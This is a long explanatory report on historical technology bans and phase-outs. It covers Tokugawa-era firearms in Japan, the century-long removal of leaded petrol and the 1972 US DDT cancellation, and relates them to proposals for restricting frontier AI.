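# Banning and phasing out technologies: the historical record and what it suggests about restricting AI

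## What counts as banning a technology, and how to tell whether a ban worked

A technology ban is a rule that forbids an activity involving a technology, such as researching, making, selling or using it. Over the past century governments have banned leaded petrol, most uses of the insecticide DDT, the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and several kinds of weapon. Many have outlawed the cloning of human beings, and a few have closed their nuclear power stations. Not all of these restrictions have lasted. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and some legislators have proposed similar rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence, and both they and their opponents cite the older cases when arguing about whether a society can refuse a technology that someone wants to build or sell.

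### Kinds of restriction

People use the word "ban" for rules that differ a good deal in what they forbid and for how long.

- A *total ban* covers every use of the technology within the territory of the rule. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use antipersonnel mines under any circumstances.
- A *partial ban* covers some uses, products, places or actors and leaves the rest lawful. In 1972 the United States stopped farmers from spraying DDT on most crops but still allowed its use against disease-carrying insects.
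- A *phase-out* is a scheduled reduction that ends at zero. Germany decided in 2011 to shut down all its nuclear power plants by a set date.
- A *phase-down* is a scheduled reduction that ends above zero. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to deep cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, a family of cooling gases, without eliminating them.
- A *moratorium* is a temporary halt that ends on a date, on a condition or by a new decision. The Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025, which *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes, asks for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement calls this a "prohibition", but a halt with conditions for ending it is a moratorium.
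- An *exemption* is a use that stays lawful under a ban, often for a limited time and subject to review. Japan's 1946 ordinance against civilian firearms, which Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, describes, let people keep hunting guns under licence.

Restrictions also differ in their point of control, the stage at which the rule applies: research, inputs, production, sale, use or disposal. Japan's Sword Abolishment Edict of 1876 applied to one kind of use. It stopped most civilians from wearing swords openly, but they could still own them and, according to Enomoto, carry them in a bag.

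Some proposals for AI would apply controls much earlier, during research and development. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could keep the option of restraining frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It describes a regime based on thresholds of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Officials would track AI chip production, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that raises general capabilities. People could keep running existing systems. A related draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research only where it materially advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification of the treaty. Work on medical diagnosis or industrial automation would stay legal, so the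 treaty would be a partial ban applied at the research stage.

### Feasibility, durability and success

A restriction is feasible if a government can adopt and enforce it. Its durability is how long it stays in law and people obey it. A restriction can be feasible without being durable. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition and promoted a chip with a government back door. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, note that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. People can also ignore a rule that is still law, so the date of a repeal is a poor measure of durability.

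A feasible and durable ban may still achieve nothing. Three tests help to tell.

The first question is whether the activity stopped. Falling legal sales are weak evidence that it did, because makers and buyers may have gone underground or abroad. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that, for this reason, prohibition alone seldom halts a technology's spread.

The second test is whether the harm fell. Harm may not fall even when the activity stops, because old stock can keep doing damage and a substitute (another product or method that does the same job at an acceptable cost) can cause new harms. Harm can also fall while the activity continues, if a rule makes people more careful.

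The third test is whether both changes would have happened without the rule. A ban introduced just as buyers lose interest in a product will pass the first two tests but deserve little credit. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so historians have to compare the trend before and after it, or compare places with and without the rule.

### Technologies that nobody built

The third test is hard to apply even to a product that was once sold in shops. It is harder to apply to a technology that never got past the planning stage, because there may be no sales, no injuries and few documents.

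Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, collected a long list of candidates for what he calls technological restraint. Some are delays. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. Other entries are projects that governments considered and dropped:

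- Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb
- radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned
- nuclear-powered aircraft
- OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet
- most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered

Maas thinks the list is probably an undercount. People remember new weapons and failed arms treaties, but a weapon that was planned and never built gets little mention, if anyone recorded it at all. Observers therefore underestimate how often states hold back. When they do come across a case, Maas says, they tend to explain it away by claiming that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to get it.

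The second problem of evidence is that this explanation is sometimes correct. Maas accepts that in some of his cases the people in charge thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others the cause was infighting, political instability or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". The list is therefore much shorter if it includes only technologies that societies refused on purpose, which excludes the flying shuttle because nobody declined it.

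The list also can't show how often restraint succeeds. For that, we would need to know how many technologies somebody seriously wanted, and we can't know that number either, because records are missing. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a narrower collection by the research group AI Impacts, at least includes only technologies that someone seemingly had a large incentive to pursue. Maas's survey supports the more modest but still useful claim that technical failure is not the only thing that stops a technology.

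### Japan's guns

Maas's list includes a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867. Writers on arms control have repeated this example for decades, but historians of Japan reject most of it.

The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Watt (1979) summarizes it in a review of the book, *A Giant Step Back*. Portuguese sailors brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. By 1575 a single army could field 10,000 gunners. But the samurai, who had spent their careers mastering the sword, objected to guns because peasants could learn to shoot quickly. From 1603 the rulers made gun manufacture a state monopoly and permitted only a tiny output. The use of guns dwindled and stopped,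 until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the Japanese saw that they could not defend themselves without them.

The newsletter essay *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* quotes Perrin's claim that Japan "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon". Even in his account, this was hardly a legal ban, since guns vanished "without ever being officially proscribed", as Kirkus Reviews (1979) put it.

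Perrin argued that Japan's experience proved people can control technology, contrary to the theory that they will inevitably use whatever they have developed. Watt was not persuaded that an oddity from a closed feudal country in a long peace could support such a general conclusion.

The larger problem is that the guns did not disappear. Enomoto draws on Japanese historians who have studied the records of feudal lords' territories, known as domains. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000, while the warrior class owned 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households held 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.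 *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation across Japan during the period.

The authorities regulated guns. Villagers could have them to hunt or to scare boar and deer off their crops, but they needed a licence, and the domain kept a register. Villages handled the daily control. Enomoto mentions a man who asked to keep his gun for another year and lost it because his neighbours judged him selfish. Enforcement was patchy. According to Galindo García, officials had to insist in 1675 on licensing measures from 1661, and a trade in unregistered "hidden guns" developed to meet demand that licensed smiths could not.

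On the first test, the activity did not stop. Licensed production fell steeply, but people continued to own guns. The record looks better on the second test. Private violence was fairly restrained for most of the period, and peasants who rose against their lords usually fired guns only as signals. Enomoto attributes this restraint to gun rules and also to courts that settled disputes between villages, severe penalties (a 1610 ordinance threatened to annihilate any village that took up weapons in a quarrel over land or water), and an informal understanding that lords and peasants would not shoot at each other.

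Specialists disagree on the third test. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes both sides. Conrad Totman wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge that peace had made them irrelevant. Alexander Astroth replied that the shogunate deliberately shut down manufacture. The production figures in Galindo García seem to support Astroth, at least in part. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, long after the civil wars had ended, so peace alone did not end the trade. Production fell most steeply after the edicts of 1657, which restricted guns in the region around the capital, and again after those edicts were extended to the whole country. Peace probably does explain why so few powerful people minded the restrictions.

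Japan's present gun law does not descend from any of this either. Enomoto traces it to the Allied occupation after 1945, when police collected 395,891 rifles and 384,212 hunting rifles by the end of March 1946.

### Why the precedents are disputed

The theory that Perrin attacked in 1979 has returned in the debate over AI. Barnett and colleagues give perhaps its fullest recent statement. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs and so has a stake in the answer. They argue that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, and that different people often make the same invention independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and societies that had no contact with each other developed writing, metalworking and irrigation. In their view, bans hold where a substitute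 exists, as coal and gas do for nuclear power, or where the payoff is slow, as with human cloning. A ban can only delay a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and they think AI is such a technology.

The examples of simultaneous invention show that progress rarely depends on one inventor, but not whether a ban can stop a technology, because no government was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. They also include only things that somebody built, which is the selection problem that Maas describes. The claim about substitutes and speed is stronger, because the historical cases can count against it.

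Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as proof that restraint fails, because many countries built them. Maas counts the same history in favour of restraint, because most nuclear weapons programmes ended without producing a weapon. Both have their facts right, and which reading matters for AI depends on whether the danger comes from the first builder or from the number of builders.

People can reject the idea that technologies are inevitable without supporting a ban. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago argues that societies can choose to advance some technologies before others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also rejects technological determinism but treats drastic policy as unnecessary.

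Believing that a technology is inevitable may affect whether it gets developed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often treated AI development as unavoidable, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal considered a pause unfeasible for the same reason. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that if artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is.

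Maas was not optimistic about restraint in AI. States and firms that held back on their own in the past tended to face a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Often a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. In August 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, he judged these features absent or weaker in AI. The point about profit has since become stronger, because developers now sell one generation of models while they train the next. But public dislike of AI may have grown. *From Slaves to Synths?* reports that some 68,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025.

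## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2026

Unlike most of the projects on Maas's list, leaded petrol was a profitable product when states dropped it. Between 1930 and 1976 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead, and the additive's makers earned money on every gallon. Yet every country has now removed lead from the fuel for its cars, though this took almost a century and small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

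### Why refiners added lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. Compressing the mixture harder gets more power from the same fuel but also heats it more, and some of it may ignite before the flame from the spark arrives. Drivers hear this as knocking. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock, so engines with higher compression need fuel with a higher rating.

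On 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who ran fuel research at General Motors, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines knocking. The compound breaks apart in the engine's heat, and the lead removes reactive fragments of fuel that would otherwise cause early ignition. The lead had to leave the engine or it would soon have clogged it, so the makers added compounds of chlorine and bromine that carried it through the exhaust into the air.

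General Motors had found other additives besides lead, and some were technically better, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the product (Kovarik, 2005). Alcohol also stopped knock, but it had to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel, whereas a penny's worth of lead would treat a gallon. In 1923 Midgley calculated that General Motors could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. The next year General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey went into business together as the Ethyl Corporation.

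### The first bans, and how they ended

In October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey became violent and began to hallucinate. Five died within a week. Others had already died at plants run by General Motors and DuPont. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The companies blamed careless workers and said the diluted product was safe for motorists. To reassure reporters, Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands and sniffed a bottle of it for a minute.

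Production stopped while the US Surgeon General, the government's chief doctor, investigated. He called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, where the companies argued that lead had no substitute. Kovarik shows that they knew this was false. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, and a Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference described how alcohol fuel was routinely used in about two dozen countries. The organizers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside their remit and closed the meeting after one day.

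Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the companies, told the conference that the companies would withdraw the product if anyone could show that it was actually dangerous, but would not give up something so valuable because of opinions. Later writers named this the Kehoe rule. It put the burden of proof on the critics and let sales continue while they looked for evidence. The opposite rule would have kept lead off the market until its makers had shown that it was safe.

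Six medical experts then had about seven months to report. They relied on a study of men who worked in garages and filling stations in Ohio, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. They also used a test by Ethyl's own laboratory in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, so they greatly underestimated how much would reach the street. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might change the answer and asked for the research to continue.

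Research continued only under the lead industry. Kehoe directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati while serving as Ethyl's medical director, and that laboratory produced most of the data on lead poisoning until 1965, as Needleman (2000) recalled in *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline*. Requiring proof from critics favours the seller, and does so much more when the seller also pays for nearly all the research. People forgot the bans of the 1920s so thoroughly that when Chicago outlawed leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although it had covered the earlier bans.

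### Patterson's ice and Needleman's teeth

Kehoe found lead in everybody and took this as evidence that it was natural and had always been in the human body. He held that the body could get rid of it and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to date the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. After he had learned to keep it out, he realized that earlier researchers had mistaken this contamination for the natural level of lead. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount. In 1969 Murozumi, Chow and Patterson reported that Greenland ice from about 800 BC held less than 0.001 micrograms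 of lead per kilogram, while modern snow there held more than 0.2. The steepest rise came after 1940.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publication so that its conclusions could be "faced and demolished". The conclusions held up, though Patterson lost research funding. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, treats Kehoe as the representative of industry and Patterson as the representative of public health in the whole struggle over airborne lead. But Patterson's measurements could show only that typical lead levels were far above natural ones, and whether those levels harmed people was a medical question.

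Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician with training in psychiatry, wanted to know how much lead children had absorbed in their early years. A blood test shows recent exposure, but lead builds up in bone and teeth, and children shed their first teeth naturally. Between 1975 and 1978 his team collected baby teeth from first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns near Boston. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, teachers checked that each tooth was the child's and rated the child's behaviour in class, while parents gave a medical and social history and took a short IQ test.

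*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) compared 58 children who had the most lead in their teeth with 100 who had the least. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on average on a standard intelligence test, and also did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Among the 2,146 children whom teachers rated, the share with behaviour problems rose steadily with the amount of lead in their teeth. None of these children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning.

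This was an observational study, so some unmeasured disadvantage could have caused both the lead exposure and the low scores. The steady rise across more than 2,000 children makes that less likely, and researchers elsewhere repeated the finding. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and lawyers for Ethyl later prompted a second investigation. Both investigations cleared him. In *Intellectual Impairment in Children with Blood Lead Concentrations below 10 µg per Deciliter*, Canfield, Henderson and colleagues (2003) later found damage at an eighth of Kehoe's adult threshold and lower.

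Needleman's study came out six years after the first federal rules on lead in petrol, so it cannot explain why the United States began to restrict it. Those rules owed at least as much to the need to protect catalytic converters, which lead damages, as to concerns about health.

### A market for unleaded fuel

In December 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90 per cent. Lead was not among these pollutants. General Motors, the largest carmaker, thought the best way to comply was a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns these gases into less harmful ones on a platinum surface. Lead ruins the platinum, so General Motors now had a reason to want lead removed from petrol. It also no longer owned Ethyl, the company that sold the lead additive, because it and Standard Oil had sold the business in 1962.

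From July 1974, the newly created Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but the smallest petrol retailers to offer an unleaded grade, so that cars with catalytic converters, which arrived with the 1975 models, would have suitable fuel. It also required carmakers to fit these cars with a filler inlet that accepted only the unleaded nozzle.

After that, demand shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol as new cars replaced old ones, and refiners had to invest in other ways of raising octane. Some drivers still put leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded, because it cost about seven cents a gallon less. In 1983 an EPA survey found that this was happening with 15.5 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded. Even so, the agency had created a growing market for unleaded petrol more than twenty years before the United States banned leaded petrol.

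### The American phase-down

In November 1973 EPA issued separate rules to protect health, after an environmental group sued and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. Petrol then contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon. The rules required refiners to cut the average across all their petrol, leaded and unleaded, to 0.5 grams over five years.

Ethyl, DuPont and others challenged the rules and won at first. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a panel of three judges wanted factual proof that lead from cars added a measurable amount to people's bodies and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. This standard was close to the Kehoe rule and nearly impossible to meet, since people absorb lead from food, paint and air, and nobody can tell from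 its effects which source it came from.

The full D.C. Circuit reversed the decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The case depended on the meaning of "will endanger" in the Clean Air Act. The majority reasoned that danger does not require injury, since a hurricane can endanger a town that it ends up missing. EPA could therefore act on "a significant risk of harm", and it could consider lead from petrol together with lead from all other sources. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, EPA would have had to wait for proof that scientists could not yet provide.

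Even so, delays pushed the first cuts back to October 1979. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) lists the limits that followed.

| From | Limit for large refineries |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon of all petrol (0.8 in the first year for refineries that made more unleaded) |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
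| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | no lead in fuel for road vehicles |

Although the limit rose from 0.5 to 1.1 in 1982, the new limit was stricter because it applied only to leaded petrol. Under the old one, a refiner could comply by making more unleaded petrol, without removing any lead from its leaded petrol.

When the Reagan White House announced in August 1981 that it would review the lead limits, all sides assumed it would weaken them, and almost nobody expected a stricter rule. Loeb recounts in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners then came out against weakening the limits, although their industry had fought lead regulation since the 1920s. Newell and Rogers explain that several large refiners had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol with less lead, and that money would be wasted if the limits were removed. These firms would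 also gain on their competitors if the limits stayed and small refineries lost their special exemptions. New health evidence in 1982 made it even harder to weaken the limits. By the mid-1980s only the small refineries and the makers of the additive still opposed the limits.

### Trading lead rights

To help the small refineries, EPA let companies trade rights to use lead. Each refinery's quarterly allowance was the limit multiplied by the amount of leaded petrol it made. At 1.1 grams per gallon, a refinery that made 100 million gallons could use 110 tonnes of lead. If it had modern equipment and needed only 80 tonnes, it could sell the rights to the other 30 to an older refinery. Rights at first sold for less than a cent a gram, so 30 tonnes would have brought in less than $300,000. Total lead use stayed within the limit, and most of the reduction came from the refineries that could make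 it most cheaply.

At 0.1 grams the same refinery was allowed only 10 tonnes a quarter. EPA eased the drop by letting refineries bank unused rights during 1985 and use them over the following two years. If the refinery used 40 of its 50 tonnes in a quarter at 0.5 grams, it could bank the other 10 and use 20 tonnes instead of 10 in a later quarter. From 1986 refineries could trade only these banked rights, and trading stopped at the end of 1987. Refineries banked 10,600 tonnes, more than EPA had predicted. Newell and Rogers cite estimates that trading and banking saved the industry hundreds of millions of dollars.

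Some firms also exploited the scheme's rules, and others broke them. Because the allowance depended on gallons produced, a filling station that mixed alcohol into leaded petrol legally counted as producing extra gallons and earned lead rights it could sell. EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but by early 1986 it was also receiving error-filled reports from some 600 of these blenders. Other firms claimed rights for petrol that did not exist, and a false right might change hands several times before anyone noticed. EPA started auditing suspect refineries in 1985, and in 1987 it proposed more than $54 million in penalties. Violations fell as audits increased. Governments have since used staged cuts with tradable allowances elsewhere, including for ozone-depleting chemicals.

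EPA stopped at 0.1 grams per gallon because of old engines. Lead cushioned the seats on which the exhaust valves close, and some engines, including those in farm machinery, might wear out without it. The agency had concluded that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon, according to *Air Pollution* (1986), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit office. EPA estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of at least $193 million, but it chose to wait. When the ban took effect in 1996, leaded fuel made up 0.6 per cent of sales. The ban exempted aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm equipment.

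### What the cuts achieved

In the mid-1970s, American children under six had an average of 16.5 µg/dL of lead in their blood. By 1996 the average was 3.6, a fall of almost 80 per cent.

Cutting the lead in petrol caused much of this fall, but probably not all of it. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) compared blood tests from a large national survey with sales of lead for petrol. Blood lead rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell over the years as refiners used less lead. In separate experiments, researchers gave the lead in petrol a distinctive isotopic signature and detected it in people's blood. Petrol seems to have supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. Paint and the solder in food cans supplied much of the rest, and exposure to those must have fallen too.

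The same EPA economists estimated that the cut from 1.1 to 0.1 grams would add $608 million to refining costs in 1986 and bring $7.8 billion in benefits. Three quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, an estimate based on research so new that EPA declined to rely on it. Without that item, the benefits were still about three times the cost. Drivers alone would save $1.1 billion on spark plugs, exhausts, oil changes and fuel, more than the refiners would spend. The $600 million estimate for children was deliberately low. It covered only medical treatment and remedial teaching for those above 25 µg/dL, and left out lasting damage and children below that level.

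Later researchers have tried to estimate the lasting damage. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 each. Tsai and Hatfield estimated in 2011 that the worldwide loss was 322 million points a year. These totals come from multiplying a small average loss by a very large number of people, so a modest error in the average changes them by millions of points. The Nation (2000) estimated that 68 million American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987.

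Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 per cent of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead, to the limits on refineries. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded petrol. The new cars needed it because the Clean Air Act had led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, so the lead limits sped up a decline that another regulation had already started.

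Additives such as methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE) replaced about a third of the octane lost in the final cuts in lead. Tens of thousands of buried fuel tanks leaked, and before 2000 MTBE had contaminated groundwater in many parts of the United States. McGarity (2019), in *MTBE*, calls this a regulatory failure and identifies five points at which EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the crisis. Lead itself remains in city soil, where children can still swallow it.

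### The rest of the world

Japan banned leaded petrol completely in 1986, and most of western Europe had done so by 2000. The World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out in 1996, on the grounds that health care savings would be more than ten times the costs. Many governments agreed but did nothing for years. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* attributes the delay to officials' uncertainty about which alternative to choose, what it would cost, and how it would affect their refineries and older cars.

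International help solved part of this problem. Twenty-five sub-Saharan African countries agreed to a phase-out at Dakar in June 2001. In 2002 the United Nations, governments, companies and campaign groups set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which began work in the same region. *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*, by NRDC, one of the founding groups, says that vehicles produced 95 per cent of lead emissions in the countries concerned. Nearly every African country met the continent's target date of 1 January 2006.

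The chemical company Innospec, by then the only legal manufacturer of tetraethyl lead in the world, had few customers left. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British courts in cases that involved bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. In Iraq it had also paid officials to make sure that a competitor's lead-free additive failed a field trial, and the bribes kept that substitute from being adopted there. Courts later sent several former executives to prison.

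By 2016 only Algeria, Iraq and Yemen still used leaded petrol widely. Algeria had to alter its refineries before it could stop, so corruption does not account for every delay. Algeria ended sales in July 2021, and on 30 August, nearly 97 years after the deaths at Bayway, the United Nations Environment Programme announced that no country still sold leaded petrol for cars.

### Leaded fuel in aircraft

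Jets burn kerosene, which needs no lead, but small aeroplanes with piston engines mostly burn aviation petrol. The most common grade, "100 low lead", may contain up to 2.1 grams of lead per gallon. That is about as much as American car petrol contained in 1973 and 21 times the 1986 limit for leaded car petrol. About 170,000 American aircraft were using leaded fuel in 2024.

Leaded aviation fuel is still lawful in both the United States and the European Union in 2026. A 2024 American statute protects it for now by requiring airports that sold it in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they can offer an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. In Alaska the deadline is the end of 2032. California will ban sales from 2031. The European Union has moved the burden of proof to the sellers. Since May 2025 a company has needed an authorization to use tetraethyl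 lead, or at least an application filed in time, and applicants have to analyse the alternatives.

Octane is the main reason the exemption has lasted so long. Many small aircraft can run on unleaded fuel, and a Swedish company has sold one since 1991. But the 30 per cent of aircraft with the most demanding engines burn about 70 per cent of the fuel, and for decades no unleaded petrol had enough octane for them. Severe knocking that would be a nuisance in a car can make an aircraft engine fail in flight, so regulators have to approve the fuel, the engine and the airframe. In 2012 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry planned to have a replacement within 11 years. The FAA approved one unleaded 100-octane fuel for the whole piston fleet in 2022, but most aircraft have yet to switch.

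The market for aviation petrol is also tiny. In 2008 Americans used about 700 gallons of car petrol for each gallon of aviation petrol, so refiners had little to gain from developing a new fuel. EPA did not formally find that lead from aircraft endangers public health until October 2023, 47 years after the court had let it act on lead from cars, and the finding set no deadline for rules. Small aircraft also have no catalytic converters for lead to ruin, so their makers never needed unleaded fuel as General Motors did.

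## DDT and other pesticides, 1939 to 2026

In June 1972, EPA cancelled nearly every use of the insecticide DDT in the United States. Health programmes in other countries went on spraying it for decades, and a few still do. People nevertheless often call the decision "the DDT ban", and some blame it for millions of deaths from malaria.

### A cheap poison that lasts

Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss company Geigy, discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects on contact. It was very cheap, and a coat on a wall kept killing insects for months. During the Second World War the Allied armies used it against the lice that carry typhus. They dusted more than a million people in Naples in the winter of 1943–44 to stop an epidemic. Malaria programmes then sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where many mosquitoes rest after biting someone. In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign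 to eradicate malaria that relied mainly on this method.

American farmers used DDT on a much larger scale, and insects soon became resistant. The few that could tolerate it survived each spraying and bred, until most of the population could tolerate it. Scientists reported resistant houseflies within a few years of the war's end. Resistance later appeared in malaria mosquitoes, partly because many of them breed near sprayed fields.

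In *Silent Spring* (1962) the biologist Rachel Carson described how DDT stays in soil and water, builds up in the bodies of animals and kills birds. She did not ask for a total ban, and one of her complaints was that heavy spraying bred resistant insects, which made insecticides less effective for controlling disease.

American use of DDT was already falling before the 1972 ban. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), it peaked at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 and had fallen to about 13 million by 1971. The agency attributed the fall to insect resistance, better alternatives, public concern and some federal restrictions dating from 1969. The ban can therefore account for less than a fifth of the total decline from the peak.

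### Why Ruckelshaus overruled his examiner

The Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists and lawyers, sued to make the government act. In January 1971 a federal court ordered formal proceedings, and EPA issued notices cancelling all remaining uses. Thirty-one companies appealed, which let them keep selling while their appeals were pending. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, twice declined to suspend sales during the hearings (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The US Department of Agriculture sided with the companies.

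In April 1972 the hearing examiner recommended keeping every use that the Department of Agriculture considered essential. He seemed to accept that DDT could harm wildlife and that substitutes existed. But he concluded that DDT did not cause cancer or birth defects, that the uses in dispute did not harm wildlife, and that its use was already falling.

Ruckelshaus overruled him on 14 June. His opinion, which EPA (1972) published in the Federal Register, depends heavily on the burden of proof. EPA's staff first had to present evidence of a risk and, if they relied on a substitute, evidence that it worked. The law then required the companies to persuade Ruckelshaus that their product was safe enough to sell. This was nearly the opposite of the Kehoe rule, which had protected leaded petrol for forty years.

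The evidence that DDT harmed birds was strong. Birds that ate it in laboratories laid eggs with abnormally thin shells. Eggs from the wild also had thinner shells than museum eggs from before DDT came into wide use, and scientists had a hypothesis that could explain the effect. The evidence that DDT harmed people was much weaker. It caused tumours in mice, but studies of exposed workers had been too short to detect cancer, and there was almost nobody free of DDT to compare them with. Ruckelshaus called the cancer risk "remote and unquantifiable" but thought it should still count against DDT unless the public gained something from continued use.

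He found that DDT brought little benefit. Cotton accounted for about 86 per cent of the DDT sold in the country in 1970, yet farmers treated only 38 per cent of their cotton acreage with it. Other insecticides, chiefly methyl parathion, also controlled cotton pests at an acceptable cost, and they broke down faster. The companies objected that insects would become resistant to these as well, but insects were already becoming resistant to DDT. His argument depended largely on the existence of a substitute. Because farmers would lose so little, he could act on uncertain evidence about human health.

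Methyl parathion was far more poisonous than DDT to the people who sprayed it, and four of them had died when tobacco growers began to use it. Ruckelshaus therefore delayed the DDT ban until the end of 1972 so that officials could train farmworkers.

The order left several uses lawful. Federal and state officials could still use DDT for public health and quarantine, under a label meant to keep it from anyone else. Growers of sweet peppers, onions and stored sweet potatoes could apply to keep using it by showing that they had no alternative and that their use would do little harm. Ruckelshaus wrote that environmental problems should be "parsed with a scalpel, not a hacksaw". The pesticide law did not cover exports, and the only American manufacturer kept making DDT for foreign buyers until the early 1980s.

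EPA ended the farm exceptions in April 1973 by cancelling the last agricultural registrations for DDT, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973). It also refused a new registration for sweet potatoes. That December a federal appeals court upheld the 1972 order "in all respects", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1973). EPA allowed emergency spraying against a forest moth in 1974, but the ban has otherwise held for more than fifty years.

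Birds recovered, with nesting pairs of bald eagles in the lower 48 states rising from about 400 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 by 2007. The ban was only part of the reason, since laws against shooting eagles and destroying their habitat must also have helped.

### The treaty's exemption for malaria

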